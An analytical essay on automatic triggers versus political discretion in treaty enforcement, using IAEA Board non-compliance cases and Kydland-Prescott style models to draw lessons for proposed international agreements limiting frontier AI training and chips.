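# Automatic Triggers and Political Discretion in Treaty Enforcement, and What They Imply for AI Agreements

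## How a treaty gets from a breach to a penalty

Treaty enforcement is what the parties to a treaty do when one of them breaks it. International law has no police force, and most international courts can hear a case only against a state that accepts their authority. The response therefore normally comes from other governments, which may suspend trade benefits, cut off technology, go to the United Nations Security Council, or do nothing. Treaties differ in how much of this response they fix in advance. Some contain an automatic trigger, a rule under which a specified finding leads to a specified consequence with no further decision by states. Many more rely on discretionary enforcement, in which a political body (a council, board or meeting whose members vote as representatives of their governments) decides case by case whether and how to respond.

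Penalties decided by a council and penalties set in advance can both go wrong. Governments on a council can protect a friend or punish a rival. A preset penalty can fall on a state that complied if inspectors wrongly report a breach, and governments that dislike the penalty have ways to avoid applying it. Most experience with these arrangements comes from nuclear inspections, world trade and a few environmental protocols. People drafting proposals for AI agreements now face the same choice, and the states they most need to bind are the two strongest.

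### The six links

Enforcing a treaty takes six steps. Monitoring produces information through site inspections, satellite photographs, and states' reports about themselves. A finding is a statement of fact, usually by inspectors or a secretariat, that a state did something the treaty forbids or failed to do something it requires. A determination is the formal decision that those facts amount to a breach. Then somebody decides on a response, governments apply the penalty, and somebody eventually has to judge that the offender has returned to good standing so that the penalty can end. If the drafters leave out a step, governments improvise it when a case arises, so the omission gives them discretion.

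A hypothetical treaty caps the computation for training one AI model at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. A laboratory in one member state trains a model with three times that amount. This would take a thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, about five weeks if each sustained 10^15 operations a second.

Monitoring may never detect this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection of a data centre at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, ten times the size of this one. The inspectors would probably depend on a whistleblower or another government's intelligence service, and a government can choose not to share what it knows about a friendly state. They might also need the host state's consent or a council's approval to enter the building.

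If inspectors get in, they may report that the laboratory exceeded the cap, or only that they could not account for five weeks of activity on a thousand chips. Only the first finding would trigger a penalty that depends on a proven excess. That finding could also be disputed, because the parties may disagree about whether there was one training run or three, and whether later refinement of the same model counts towards the total. A limit on what a model can do, rather than on the computation used to train it, would need even more interpretation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits of that kind, concedes that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

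Political discretion continues after the decision on how to respond to a breach, which is the step people usually have in mind when they call a treaty political. International agencies seldom carry out penalties themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything alone. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an equivalent agency for AI would meet similar constraints. If the penalty is a ban on chip exports, each exporting government has to write the ban into its own rules and enforce it on its own companies, and some will do so more strictly than others. Politics can also affect when a country returns to good standing, because a friendly majority can declare a problem solved too early.

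"Automatic" and "discretionary" therefore describe individual links, and a single treaty usually contains both kinds. Under the treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes, strict oversight of a model would begin at a fixed amount of training computation, an almost automatic trigger, but a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This is wide discretion, though it rests with a technical body whose members act as experts, not as government representatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes escalating responses, with serious or repeated violations going to a multilateral enforcement body, so someone has to decide which violations are serious.

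An accused state can escape a penalty if just one step in the process is discretionary and its allies sit on the body that decides it. A penalty that follows automatically from a finding of breach therefore gives no protection against favouritism if a political body makes the finding.

### Four grades of decision

Within a single link, the decision can be more or less open. Four grades cover most of what drafters have tried or proposed:

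1. A free vote. Nothing happens unless the body votes for it, and any member may vote, including the accused. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit, belongs here, since it votes on whether a state has broken its nuclear safeguards obligations.
2. A vote without the accused. Consensus minus one, a rule requiring the agreement of all members except the accused state, is the standard form.
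3. A measure that goes ahead unless stopped. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that has won a dispute against a partner that still does not comply may get permission to retaliate unless every member, the winner included, agrees to refuse it.
4. A consequence that carries itself out. A chip licence that lapses unless renewed would be of this kind, because the processor would stop or slow down on the expiry date without any vote.

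The grades rank penalties by how much they depend on a fresh political choice, not by how hard they are to block, which also depends on the size of the majority required. In a council of 20 governments that includes the accused, a free vote by simple majority with everybody voting would require the accused to find nine allies to tie the vote and defeat the motion. Under consensus minus one, the accused loses its own vote but needs only one ally, so a state with a single loyal ally is safer under this rule, even though it sounds stricter. Under the WTO's form of the third grade, known as reverse consensus, the accused would need the support of all 19 others, including the government that brought the complaint, which practically never happens.

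The fourth grade is less automatic than it looks, because somebody has to issue the renewals. If a council votes on each one, a blocked vote imposes the penalty instead of preventing it, so a complying state can lose its chips because a rival refused to approve the renewal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a more extreme design in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any party can halt development by withholding its key, without a vote and at its complete discretion.

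*Treaty-Following AI* describes a more distant possibility, in which AI agents carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If that worked, there would be no breach to penalize, but it depends on technical and legal conditions that the article treats as unsettled. The agent would also still have to interpret the treaty to determine whether an order breaches it. One of the article's answers is a special body to settle disputed interpretations, which again raises the question of who sits on that body.

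### How allies shield a state

Shielding means that a government uses its role in the procedure to spare another state a consequence. The most direct way is to vote no, but the vote is public, and the government has to defend it to everyone who believes the finding.

Abstaining carries less political risk than voting against a penalty, but how much it helps the accused depends on the counting rule. Suppose that in a council of 20, nine governments vote for a penalty, six vote against and five abstain. The motion passes if it needs a majority of votes cast, but fails if it needs a majority of all members, which is eleven. Under the second rule, the five abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

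Delay attracts even less notice. An ally asks for a further report, a second laboratory's opinion, or time for quiet diplomacy, and each of these may be a good idea. But a penalty is useful only within the response window, the time between detecting a breach and the point at which a response can no longer undo the breacher's gain. The training run in the invented case takes five weeks, so if a council that meets quarterly postpones the item once, the model will be finished before the next meeting.

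Allies can also bargain over wording. A resolution that "expresses concern" and one that records a breach may rest on the same inspection report, but only the second makes the determination that the later steps depend on. An ally that chairs the meeting, or can persuade the chair, may keep the item off the agenda altogether. That leaves no vote and hardly any public record, so a study of voting results alone will understate how much states shield their allies. States can use the same tools against a rival by calling an emergency session, setting a short deadline, or pushing for harsher wording than the facts support.

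The strongest states may not need an ally to block a penalty. Finke notes that in much of the literature on AI agreements, violations lead to sanctions or to the Security Council, as in other treaties. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, both hold a veto there, so either could block a Council penalty against itself.

### Uneven enforcement and justified differences

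Enforcement is uneven when two states commit similar breaches but face different consequences because of who they are or who their friends are. When the consequences differ because the breaches did, enforcement is differentiated, and the difference is not shielding. Lawyers usually accept gravity, cooperation and intent as grounds for a difference. A laboratory that exceeds a cap by a tenth through a counting error, and whose government reports it the same week, has committed a less serious breach than a ministry that hides a training run a hundred times over the limit. A clause that punished both alike would be even, but few governments would think it fair or agree to it.

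The reasons that justify a lighter penalty can also be used to disguise favouritism. A council member protecting a country that buys its exports will argue that the breach was technical, that the government is cooperating, or that there was no intent, without mentioning trade. Intent is the easiest of these to abuse, since outsiders can seldom observe it and people readily assume good faith in a friend. A useful test is whether a drafter could have written the reason down beforehand without naming a state, in terms that inspectors can check. "The party reported the breach before any inspector asked" passes this test, while "The party has shown a constructive attitude" fails because inspectors cannot check it.

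Even with such a test, bias is hard to prove. Serious breaches of most treaties are rare, so an observer seldom has two cases that differ only in who the accused's allies are, and someone can nearly always attribute a difference in outcome to a difference in the gravity of the breaches.

Two other inequalities are easy to confuse with uneven enforcement. The first is unequal obligations, which a body could still enforce evenly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The second is that the same penalty can hurt some states much more than others. A ban on chip imports would severely harm a state that buys all its AI processors and barely affect one that makes its own. Finke similarly concludes that in an agreement without any shared means of shutting down chips, only minor material factors would bind the great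 powers, and their main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging their reputation. Penalties could therefore fall unevenly on the strongest parties even if no state were shielded from enforcement.

### What an AI agreement might limit

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on three things, one of which is training computation. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the estimates the paper uses, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling.

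The limits on chips are mainly meant to make the limit on training verifiable. The parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The draft also prohibits certain research into AI methods, because a cap on training alone would become less effective as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Interviews and whistleblowers would be among the means of checking compliance with that ban. The governing body would be an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China.

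Other proposals are milder. Some would allow training above a threshold if it is audited, and Finke studies a cap that rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include remote kill-switches and three include expiring chip licences.

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reported in September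 that the EU's ratification was still the only one. Even in force, the convention would change little for frontier development, because it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its conference of the parties would have no power to impose sanctions.

Diplomacy on AI has so far produced calls for action and discussions. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

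Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore lacks even a monitoring step. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own proposed agreement does not yet exist, and VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any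 form of globalist regulation" of AI.

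## What happens when a political body decides: the IAEA Board

By 2015 the IAEA had more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*). Its cases concern safeguards, the declarations and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The rule for handling a breach predates that treaty and is a single paragraph, Article XII.C, in the IAEA's 1957 Statute.

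### Article XII.C, step by step

The article sets out five steps:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff, the Secretariat.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to remedy it at once.
5. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

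The word "shall" governs every step except the third, the Board's determination, which diplomats call a "finding of non-compliance". The duties in the fourth and fifth steps arise only if the Board makes that finding. The penalties are optional. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance or ask for equipment back, and the General Conference of all members may suspend the state's membership rights on the Board's recommendation. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, so an accused state has most reason to fear the fifth step.

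The Board has 35 member governments, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Governors first try to reach consensus. If they vote on a breach, a simple majority of those present and voting is enough, so abstentions count for neither side.

Non-compliance has no agreed definition. The Secretariat's glossary defines it circularly, as a violation of a safeguards agreement. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) argues that because the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council, the term has to mean a material breach, one serious enough to bear on international peace. Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, sets a lower bar in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), counting any long-running or deliberately concealed failure to declare nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can check much of Goldschmidt's test against records, whereas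 under Carlson's the Board must judge whether the lapse could be part of a path to a weapon, which leaves more room for members' sympathy or suspicion to affect the decision.

In practice, IAEA staff also use discretion in steps that the Statute makes mandatory. Inspectors and their managers settle many anomalies directly with the state, and the head of the safeguards department decides which cases are credible enough to take to the Director General. North Korea's declaration and the inspectors' first findings differed by 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams that technically counts as a discrepancy. The staff debated at length before they told the Director General.

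The Director General's role in reporting non-compliance changed in 2003. Ten years earlier, Hans Blix, then Director General, had reported that North Korea was in non-compliance, and the Board confirmed it the next day. When Iran's case came up, his successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to do the same. They advised that he could choose whether and when to report, and whether to use the term "non-compliance." He wrote of "breaches" instead, and by 2015 the Secretariat had still not used the term again. Findlay approves, because the governments on the Board then have to take responsibility for the accusation. Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, sees an advantage in Blix's approach, because governments would be less likely to dismiss a technical body's verdict as politically motivated and the Board would find it easier to act by consensus.

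The fifth step depends on how one reads the word "may" in paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, which says the Board "may" report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. Findlay reads this as a move away from the automatic report that the Statute implies. Carlson disagrees, arguing from the negotiating history that the negotiators expected inspectors would seldom be able to prove diversion, and wrote "may" to let the Board report a state on strong suspicion, without allowing it to leave an established breach unreported. Even on Carlson's reading, the Board can wait, because the Statute sets no deadline.

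### Eight cases

Between 1991 and 2011 the Board found six states in non-compliance. It also discussed breaches by South Korea and Egypt but did not find either state in non-compliance. The table draws mainly on Findlay and Goldschmidt. Votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining. Months are counted from the first report to the Board, written or oral, except for Iran, where the count starts at the first written report.

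| State | What was undeclared | Cooperation | Months to decision | Outcome | The state or its friends on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Nuclear weapons programme | Under Security Council orders after defeat in war | Under 1 | Determination, 31–1–3; reported to the Council | Iraq itself, which voted against |
| Romania, 1992 | 100 milligrams of separated plutonium | New government asked for the inspection | 1 day | Non-compliance recorded by the chair; reported for information | None visible, as there was no vote |
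| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium separation and two suspected waste sites | Refused a special inspection | 9 | Determination, 28–2–4; reported to the Council | China and Libya, which voted against |
| Libya, 2004 | Enrichment equipment and weapon design documents | Volunteered the programme and gave it up | Under 3 | Determination; reported for information only | United States and Britain, which had negotiated its disarmament |
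| Iran, 2005 | 1.6 kg of uranium gas used to test centrifuges; about 830 kg of other uranium materials | Partial and inconsistent | 27 | Determination, 22–1–12; reported to the Council five months later | Venezuela, which voted against; Russia and China, which abstained |
| Syria, 2011 | A reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 | One visit, then three years of refusals | 36 | Determination, 17–6–11; reported to the Council | Russia and China, which voted against |
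| South Korea, 2004 | About 200 milligrams of enriched uranium; plutonium experiments | Disclosed the enrichment itself, after earlier refusals | Under 3 | No determination | South Korea itself; its ally the United States |
| Egypt, 2005 | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, enriched fuel rods | Admitted inspectors after the agency raised the matter | Under 1 | No determination | United States, a major aid donor |

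Support for a determination fell from 31 votes to 28, then 22, then 17. Findlay takes this as evidence that the Board has become more politicized. But the cases also differed in strength. In 1991 inspectors could see Iraq's programme on the ground, while in 2011 they had to infer the purpose of a Syrian building that Israel had bombed and the Syrian authorities had cleared away. Support also did not fall steadily, since 27 governments voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Syrian resolution passed with 17 votes, fewer than half of the Board's 35 seats, so it would have failed if the Statute had required a majority of all Board members.

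The clearest signs of favouritism come from the case of South Korea, which never came to a vote. In August 2004 the country told the agency that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of older work, including plutonium experiments in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but the Board adopted no resolution, and its chair only summed up the discussion. The State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, while Under Secretary John Bolton suggested reporting the case to the Security Council, and some suspected he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. In the end the American ambassador told the Board that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting.

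Romania is the nearest comparison. Its government also came forward, over a tiny quantity of material, yet the Board sent the case to the Council for information. South Korea's record was worse in one respect, because it had refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. There is an innocent explanation for the difference in treatment. Romania's new rulers were exposing the regime they had replaced, and hardly anyone noticed the report, whereas by 2004 a report to the Council grouped a state with Iraq and North Korea. But the Board could still have reported South Korea for information, as it had reported Libya only eight months before.

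Egypt had more undeclared material, and some of the experiments with it ran until 2003. Egypt attributed its failures to confusion about its obligations, and ElBaradei, who was himself Egyptian, attributed them to sloppiness. Goldschmidt accepts that there was no sign of military involvement in Egypt or South Korea, but he considers both clear cases of non-compliance. He thinks Egypt probably benefited from the South Korean precedent and from the Board's reluctance to put it in the same category as Iran.

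The Board treated Libya more gently than any other state that had pursued a weapon. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his programme, after months of talks with Britain and the United States that the IAEA knew nothing about. In March 2004 the Board declared Libya in non-compliance, praised it for taking corrective action, and sent the case to the Council "for information purposes only". Libya posed little threat because it was surrendering its equipment. A year after the invasion of Iraq, the Libyans also wanted assurance that no Council member would use the report to justify an attack. Other governments hoped that leniency would encourage Iran to cooperate. The phrase "for information purposes only" does not bind the Council, but all five permanent members were on the Board and at least acquiesced. The Council responded with a statement welcoming Libya's decision.

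States can also influence a case before it reaches the Board, by choosing when to share evidence. The United States had concluded by 2007 that Syria was building a reactor, but gave the IAEA its evidence only in April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed the site. By the time the agency could investigate, Syria had razed the site and built over it.

Politics also affected cases after the Board had voted. The Security Council responded to the 1993 report on North Korea with a mild statement and then, because China objected to anything firmer, a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. In Iraq's case, politics helped keep the nuclear file open. In 1997 Blix suggested informally that the Council could declare Iraq's nuclear disarmament goals met, but the United States did not want to give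 other Council members an argument for lifting sanctions. The Council lifted the last of its weapons-related sanctions in December 2010. Iraq's chemical, biological and missile files would have kept some sanctions in place until the 2003 war anyway, but the IAEA had no set procedure for closing a case.

### Why Iran took 27 months

ElBaradei reported on 10 November 2003 that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and breached its safeguards agreement. The Board had known the essential facts for 22 months when it declared Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, in a resolution that cited the failures detailed in that report.

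The delay began with a disagreement that had not arisen in earlier cases. In 2003 the United States lobbied for an immediate finding of "non-compliance" and pressed ElBaradei to use that word, which it expected to lead straight to the Security Council. He declined because he feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His supporters say that he also wanted to leave time for diplomacy and avert a military attack. The United States had just led the invasion of Iraq, and many governments on the Board feared that the same would happen to Iran.

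In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany made a bargain with Iran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the three ministers said the Board should then be able to resolve the matter. Iran understood this to mean that the three governments would not seek a report to the Security Council. The bargain split the Western governments. In March 2004 Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong language and the three Europeans wanted something milder. The Board adopted a text that, by ElBaradei's account, pleased both Washington and Tehran.

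After Iran resumed making centrifuges in mid-2004, the Board announced that it would decide in November whether further steps were needed. The day before the agency circulated its November report, Iran signed a second agreement with the Europeans. It agreed to suspend enrichment again if they did not support reporting it to the Security Council. The Board put off its decision once more. It received no written report on Iran in the first half of 2005, apparently to give the agreement time to work.

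Iran broke the second suspension in August 2005, under a new president, and the Europeans lost patience. Even then, they had to drop reporting Iran to the Security Council from their draft because Russia and China opposed it. The Board voted to report Iran in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the wider inspections. UN sanctions followed in December 2006, three and a half years after ElBaradei's first written report.

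### The determination of June 2025

The Board declared Iran in non-compliance for a second time on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had not explained them to the agency's satisfaction. The resolution relied on paragraph 19 because the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Nineteen governments voted for it and three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, while 11 abstained and two did not vote. As in 2005, the Board postponed its report to the Security Council.

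Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the vote did not set the attack in motion. But the timing damaged the Board's standing in Tehran. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the resolution politically motivated and accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of helping to bring about both the vote and the bombing. Russia's foreign ministry blamed the Western governments that had sponsored the resolution. The resolution had not alleged a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, and Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of one.

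The Board's vote about missing information was followed by a war. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, which left the agency with even less information. UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure that did not depend on the Board. In November 2025 the Board voted again, 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by declaring a recent inspection arrangement void.

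### Goldschmidt's remedies

Goldschmidt proposed two changes. First, the Board would decide that any report from the Director General about a particular state's safeguards counts as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. Nobody could then argue, as Iran did, that the Board had no legal basis to act because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance." Second, the Board would retroactively declare South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and send both cases to the Council for information only.

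This rule would settle what a report means and leave the governors to decide what to do about it. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a formal determination if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. A majority could still protect a friendly state, but it would have to explain publicly why an acknowledged report of non-compliance deserved no response.

The second change is for the Security Council to adopt two binding resolutions in advance that would apply to any state. The first would require a state that the IAEA had found in non-compliance, and that did not cooperate fully, to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation temporarily. Under the second, if such a state gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did, the notice would count as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender the material and equipment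 it had received under safeguards.

Such a resolution would need the consent of the five permanent members only once, before they knew who the offender would be, so none of them could later veto the penalty to help an ally. They could still help an ally at the Board, because the penalty would depend on the Board's determination, and somebody would have to judge whether the state was cooperating fully. The burden would fall on countries other than these five, since the treaty allows the five to have nuclear weapons.

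Goldschmidt anticipates the objection that, under his first proposal, the Secretariat might write fewer special reports because each would amount to an accusation. It might instead put serious breaches in its annual safeguards report, which is less detailed and not fully public. He thinks this risk is very low, because the Secretariat would ruin its credibility if it played down a breach that later proved to be part of a hidden programme. It would also have less reason to hold back, because Libya's case showed that a report need not lead to punishment.

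The record supports the objection more than Goldschmidt allows. ElBaradei chose his words on Iran with their consequences in mind, and for half of 2005 he let oral briefings replace written reports. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, he threatened to take a dispute over the matter to the Board, Egypt backed down, and he sent no report. If a Director General already weighs the consequences of a report, making them automatic gives him another reason not to write it. Goldschmidt's related proposal, that the annual report name states with unresolved problems, would limit the damage by making it harder to keep those problems quiet.

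### The case for discretion

There is also a case for the Board's decision on South Korea. The government found the laser experiments while preparing a wider declaration to the agency, reported them, let inspectors in, dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body. The quantities were far too small for a weapon. By 2007 the agency had concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the best result it gives any state. If the Board had been required to send the case to the Security Council, other governments that discovered old lapses in their laboratories would have had a reason not to report them. Inspectors learn a good deal from such admissions, so a rule that punishes governments for making them could leave the agency with less information.

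Carlson adds that many failures to declare come from poor training, misunderstanding or weak national regulators. The Secretariat has resolved some of them without involving the Board. Paragraph 19 requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The negotiators included this protection so that trivial matters would not lead to accusations of diversion. Findlay concludes from the eight cases that no definition would remove the difficulty, because the hard cases are ambiguous and any wording would need interpreting when a case arose.

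Defenders of the delay can also point to what it obtained from Iran. The 2003 suspension covered production of the gas that centrifuges enrich, and Goldschmidt, who criticises the delay, notes that Iran could not enrich uranium domestically without this gas. Iran agreed to the second suspension while the Board was openly threatening to act. Once the Board carried out the threat in 2006, Iran ended the wider inspections and the agency lost access. On this view, the threat gave the Board more leverage before it was carried out, and a rule that triggered a report in November 2003 would have given up that leverage at the start.

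There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. Iran resumed centrifuge work within a year of the first suspension and broke the second after nine months, and nobody can know whether an early report to the Council would have won a longer pause or driven Iran out of the treaty. The argument also justifies delay only while the state is making concessions in return, and Syria made none during its three years of refusals. South Korea's disclosure supports a lighter consequence, but it does not explain why the Board avoided a determination, since Libya and Romania had each received one without any penalty.

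## Deciding whether to bind in advance

A body with discretion can do whatever a rule would have required, and it can also make exceptions. Nothing in the IAEA's Statute, for example, stopped the Board from treating South Korea as it had treated Romania. A binding rule takes some of these options away, but it can also change what people do beforehand, because they act on what they expect the government to do later. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the case for fixed monetary rules looked weak until 1977, because a central bank could always adopt a desirable policy by discretion. That year, Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this reasoning left out the effect of expectations.

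### Time inconsistency

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses are standing, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. Knowing this, people build there, and the government ends up paying for the dams. If people believed the government would refuse to protect the houses, the plain would stay empty at no cost. But they don't believe it, because the government would have no reason to keep refusing once families had moved in, so the government needs a law against building.

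This is time inconsistency: a threat that was worth making beforehand is not worth carrying out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott put it in a two-period model. Let S be the benefit to society, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

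The part before the multiplication sign is how much the expected policy changes what people do in the first period, and the part in brackets is what that change is worth. By the second period people have already acted, so the policymaker ignores the whole term. In treaty enforcement, π₂ is the penalty and x₁ is the decision to break the treaty, so the ignored term is the value of having deterred this breach. The punishers then weigh only how much punishing would hurt them and what it would do for their reputation in later cases.

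### An ally and a rival

Suppose a state gains 10 by breaking a treaty and loses 15 if it is punished. The governments that punish it gain 3 in reputation, because others learn to take their threats seriously. They also lose 1 through diplomatic friction and reduced trade if the offender is a rival, or 6 if it is an ally.

If the enforcers have discretion, they punish a rival, because doing so leaves them 3 − 1 = 2 better off. The rival foresees this and complies, since a breach would bring it 10 − 15 = −5. Punishing an ally would leave the enforcers 3 worse off, so they don't do it. The ally foresees this and breaks the treaty for a gain of 10. The enforcers apply the same test to both states, which is whether punishing leaves them better off. Kydland and Prescott likewise stress that policymakers should lose their discretion even though they are not "stupid or evil", because the problem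 comes from choosing what is best at the time.

Now suppose a binding rule imposes the penalty on any state caught in breach. Both states face a loss of 5, and both comply, so the enforcers never incur the loss of 6 from punishing a breach. They would gladly sign such a rule beforehand, but if the ally miscalculated and broke the treaty anyway, they would want to be released from the rule.

All of this assumes that the enforcers always learn of a breach. If they detect it with probability p, and the offender keeps its gain either way, a breach is worth 10 − 15p on average, which is negative only when p is above two thirds. At 60 per cent, a breach is worth 1, so both states cheat. The binding rule then leaves the enforcers worse off than discretion would, because they must punish an ally they would rather spare and they deter nobody. If the penalty arrives within the response window and also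 wipes out the gain, a breach is worth 10 − 25p, and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Without the quick response, doubling the penalty to 30 would lower the threshold to one third, but it would also double the harm to a state that inspectors wrongly accused.

### Delegating to someone with different priorities

Instead of binding itself to a rule, a government can hand the decision to somebody with different priorities. Rogoff (1985) examined this option for inflation in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government is tempted to inflate once wages and prices are set. People expect this, and the country gets the inflation without any fall in unemployment. Rogoff's solution is a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than society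 does. Such a person has less reason to raise inflation unexpectedly, so people expect lower inflation and get it.

For sanctions, the equivalent is an official or agency that cares less than the governments do about upsetting allies. In the example, an agency that gave the diplomatic cost some weight, but less than half its full weight, would count the 6 as less than 3 and punish the ally.

Rogoff also found that the ideal extra weight on inflation is large but finite, because a banker who puts extra weight on inflation lets employment swing too much when the economy suffers a large shock. The same holds for an enforcement agency. An agency that counts 40 per cent of the diplomatic cost will punish any offender whose punishment costs the governments less than 7.5, which covers the ally. It will hold back if punishing would cost them 40, say because it risked a war, whereas an agency that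 ignored the cost would go ahead. But the offenders whose punishment would cost that much are mostly great powers, so a sensibly moderate agency would spare the states that an AI agreement most needs to bind.

A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that under some conditions society does better by giving an ordinary central banker the right target than by appointing an unusually strict one. A treaty drafter could likewise give ordinary officials a narrow instruction, such as to impose the penalty whenever inspectors confirm an excess, and keep diplomatic relations out of their mandate. Either version solves only the problem of deciding whether to impose the penalty. If governments still have to apply it themselves, each of them faces the cost of 6 again.

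### Adding a waiver

Few governments would sign a rule with no way out, so suppose the treaty lets the enforcers waive a penalty after the rule has triggered it. Using the waiver lowers their payoff by w, through embarrassment and lost credibility. When the ally breaks the treaty, they lose 3 overall if they let the penalty run and w if they waive it, so they will spare the ally whenever w is less than 3. They will never waive the penalty for the rival, because punishing it leaves them 2 better off.

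When waiving the penalty carries little burden, then, the treaty produces the same results as discretion. The rival complies and the ally does not, even though the penalty is still automatic in the text. The burden needed to prevent this also depends on the offender. If punishing a partner carried a burden of 20, a waiver would have to carry a burden of more than 17.

A rule that is usually enforced may still fail to deter breaches. If enforcers detect 80 per cent of breaches and the penalty is 15, they must penalise at least five in six of those they detect to deter a breach worth 10. A rule that governments waive one time in four would fail, although its enforcement record would look strict.

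### Four premises

The argument for binding, once the detection probability is high enough, needs four more things to be true:

1. Drafters can describe the breaches that matter before they happen.
2. Later cases will resemble the ones the drafters had in mind.
3. The governments that wrote the rule cannot rewrite it when it hurts a friend.
4. A state that expects the same treatment as everyone else is readier to join.

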